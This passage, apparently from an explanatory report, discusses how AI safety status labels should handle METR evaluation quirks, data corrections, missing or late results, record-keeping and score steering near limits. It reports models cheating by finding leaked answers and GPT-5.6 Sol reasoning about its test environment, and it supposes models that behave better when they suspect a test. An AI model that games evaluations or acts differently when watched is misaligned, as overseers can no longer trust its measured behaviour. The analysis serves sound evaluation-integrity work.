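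None of the three treatments is clearly right. One reason to count cheating as failure is that a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But this rule can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the affected attempts, which seems neutral, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

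How to count a leaked answer that the model finds should depend on the purpose of the label. Finding one is poor evidence that AI can take over long research projects, but it is the behaviour a test should detect if the limit concerns the ability to get round restrictions. An operator has to choose how to count these answers before the test, and should publish the results of the alternatives whenever they put the model on different sides of the limit.

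METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. It said the review did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anyone who publishes a status should likewise state who could have blocked its publication.

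### When a correction moves an old value across the limit

Even a careful tracker sometimes has to change results it has already published. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates. If people need time $t$ for a task, the predicted chance that the model succeeds is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also penalised large values of $\beta$, which made every curve too shallow. Removing this mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained later that month.

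The same mistake had the opposite effect on the 80% horizon, generally making it too low. That horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so a steeper curve brings it closer to $h$. Correcting the mistake could therefore move a model below a limit on the first measure and above a limit on the second.

Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that METR published an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February and lowered it to about 12 hours on 3 March. If there had been a limit of 13 hours, an error in the analysis would have put the model over it for eleven days. The corrected interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so neither estimate was strong evidence about whether the model exceeded that limit.

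Rewriting past values gives researchers the best available data. If old values keep a known error, a trend that includes them is wrong, and the change from 14.5 to 12 hours could look like a decline in the model. But rewriting also removes the record of why past decisions were made. A company that restricted the model on 20 February would seem to have acted without cause. Nobody could count the tracker's false alarms, and an operator could quietly erase embarrassing labels.

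Keeping every label as issued preserves the record that people relied on and spares the operator disputes about old results. But after finding an error, the operator continues to display a label it knows is wrong, and values from before and after the correction aren't comparable.

When a label is corrected, it is usually best to publish both the original and the corrected version. The original shows what people could have known at the time, and the corrected one shows what the data support now. Interested parties will quote whichever version suits them, so the operator should say in advance which version governs which decision. One sensible rule is to judge past conduct by the original label and, from the day of the correction, base current restrictions on the corrected one.

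METR's tracker provides much of what readers need to check a status. METR keeps a dated log that records the March mistake, publishes its code and raw data, and still shows results from its older set of tasks beside the newer ones. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 48 minutes on the old set and about 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, so under a five-hour limit its status would depend on which set was used. The new estimate reflects a different set of tasks, 228 instead of 170, rather than a correction. METR (2026) found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included.

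Some defensible choices change the result more than the March mistake did. On METR's private tasks alone, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the fitted curve became steeper and the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. An operator with a ten-hour limit could use either fact to argue for a different label. The operator should apply any change of method to every system, including those it doesn't help.

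### Missing and late results

After an outage that leaves three days without measurements, "the 7-day average" can mean two things. An average of the last seven measurements covers ten days, so the label reacts more slowly. An average of whatever arrived in the last seven days uses only 1,600 requests, which raises the standard error from 0.41 to 0.54 percentage points. An agent at 5.4% would then have a 24% chance of being labelled safe instead of 17%.

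These figures assume that the outage has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. Suppose instead that a faulty update raises the true rate from 4% to 8% for three days and also crashes the test software. The four remaining days average 4%, so the label is "safe", although the agent's average true rate for the week is 5.7%. An agent that deletes files might well cause measurements to be lost like this.

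Counting all the missing requests as harmful would give 45%, and counting them all as harmless would give 2.3%. Neither figure is a useful estimate, but the wide gap between them shows that the remaining data prove little. The operator can require at least five of the seven measurements and publish "not enough data" when there are fewer. An agent labelled unsafe before the outage should keep that label during it, because otherwise a developer could get a better label by switching off the test. The rules for Germany's emergency brake likewise specified in advance how to treat Sundays and holidays.

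Late grading makes the newest average look too good. Suppose reviewers identify half of a day's harmful actions on the same day and another 10% on each of the next five days. For a steady true rate of 6%, the 7-day average on the day of publication shows only

$$6\% \times \frac{0.5+0.6+0.7+0.8+0.9+1+1}{7} \approx 4.7\%$$

and the label is "safe". The latest daily reading is just 3%, so the chart seems to show rapid improvement. This false improvement reappears every day at the right-hand edge of the chart, while the older readings rise to 6%.

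The operator can divide each day's count by the share of cases that reviewers have usually found by that point in grading. Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate a *nowcast*. The correction removes the bias if grading proceeds at its usual pace, but it makes recent readings noisier. In the example, the standard error of the newest reading is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a fully graded one. Waiting until grading is complete avoids both problems but delays every warning by five days.

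METR waits to publish a model's score until people have reviewed suspected cheating, because a score published earlier would count cheating as success. The roughly 1,000 runs for a model take about a day in theory, but breakdowns and this review extend the process to at least one or two weeks.

### What to publish with the label

A short record can contain everything a reader needs to recalculate the status. The table shows an example for day 8 of the invented series and compares it with the monitoring guidelines that Sidhu and colleagues propose in their paper on incident governance.

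| Field | Entry for day 8 | Closest guideline in Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw series | 22, 19, 16, 21, 18, 20 and 27 harmful actions | Record inputs, outputs and model version |
| Number of tests | 400 a day, 2,800 in total, no missing days | None |
| Average and interval | 5.11% (4.3% to 5.9%) | None |
| Rule version | 1.0, in force since day 1 | Log and validate changes to thresholds |
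| Date and cause of status change | Safe to unsafe on day 8; a count of 27 replaced one of 17; no change to the agent | Keep a time-stamped record of changes to the system |
| Past false alarms | None recorded; the label began on day 7 | Set tolerances for false and missed alarms, and count both |

Sidhu and colleagues also ask operators to store records so that unauthorised changes are detectable. For example, each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. This reveals edits to the record, but not data that was false when it was entered.

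Their guidelines are mainly for an organisation's own records and its auditors, but a public label needs a public record. The number of tests and the interval matter more in a public record, because outsiders can't ask the engineers how much data a figure is based on. The operator can publish daily counts without publishing the test requests.

The incident report form that Sidhu and colleagues propose would also suit late results. It has separate dates for when an incident began, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. Reports are initial, follow-up or final. A status could carry similar marks, so that readers know whether a change of label is provisional.

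False alarms are harder to count than the table suggests, because nobody can observe the true rate. The operator has to define them in advance, for example as unsafe labels that a follow-up test of several thousand requests did not confirm. An operator who decides afterwards which alarms were false can make any monitor look accurate.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds at regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes to the system. This makes sense for a change detector's settings, but it is risky for a limit on acceptable harm. Suppose an operator resets the limit every quarter to one percentage point above the previous quarter's average. An agent that starts at 4% and worsens by 0.8 points a quarter reaches 7.2% after a year without ever crossing the limit. Changing the limit should require a public reason and a new version number.

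*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators who refine a test to record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. This best practice document, from a network of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also says that scoring criteria and graders should stay the same when evaluators compare models or points in time. It mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, but a safety label needs the same record-keeping and consistency. An operator who must replace a grader can run both graders on the same requests for a full averaging window and publish both averages. Common practice may take time to form, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent methods as only beginning to emerge.

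### Steering just below a known limit

Developers who know the rule can aim for a result just below the limit, which is sometimes what the rule is for. A developer who lowers an agent's true rate of harmful actions from 6% to 4.9% prevents 1,100 of them in every 100,000 requests. If 4.9% is still too dangerous, the limit is too high, and hiding the limit would not make the agent safer.

A more serious problem is that a developer can lower the measured rate without lowering the true rate. Suppose an operator tests an agent on the same 400 requests every day, and the agent acts harmfully on 24 of them, or 6%. A developer who learns which requests these are and patches five of them brings the result down to 4.75%, but the rate on new requests could still be 6%.

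*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR's time-horizon data contained only 14 samples in the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell, and that the topic of each sample was public. A company could therefore improve its score by training on similar tasks, perhaps without intending to.

Operators can publish the rule and keep the test items secret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the categories of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before the decision to release a model, and having independent bodies hold the test material under controlled access. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, initially with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The operator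 can also publish a hash of the secret items beforehand and release the items after retiring them, so that outsiders can eventually check the test too.

A gap between scores on public and private items can be a sign of steering, but doesn't prove it. For most models, removing METR's public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, removing them lowered it by 40%, almost entirely because of a few tasks in which a model has to optimise something. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores seemed legitimate because the model is particularly good at such work.

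Keeping test items secret helps less when a model can recognise a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, even new secret items will underestimate its rate of bad behaviour, so the operator has to compare the results with a sample of real use.

Keeping the limit secret would make steering harder, but it would also let the operator move the limit after seeing a result. Aiming for 4.9% is already unattractive when an unsafe label has serious consequences, because chance flips the label of an agent that close to the limit dozens of times a year. The proof-of-safety rule from the previous section makes that target even less attractive, because the rule requires a weekly average below about 4.25%.
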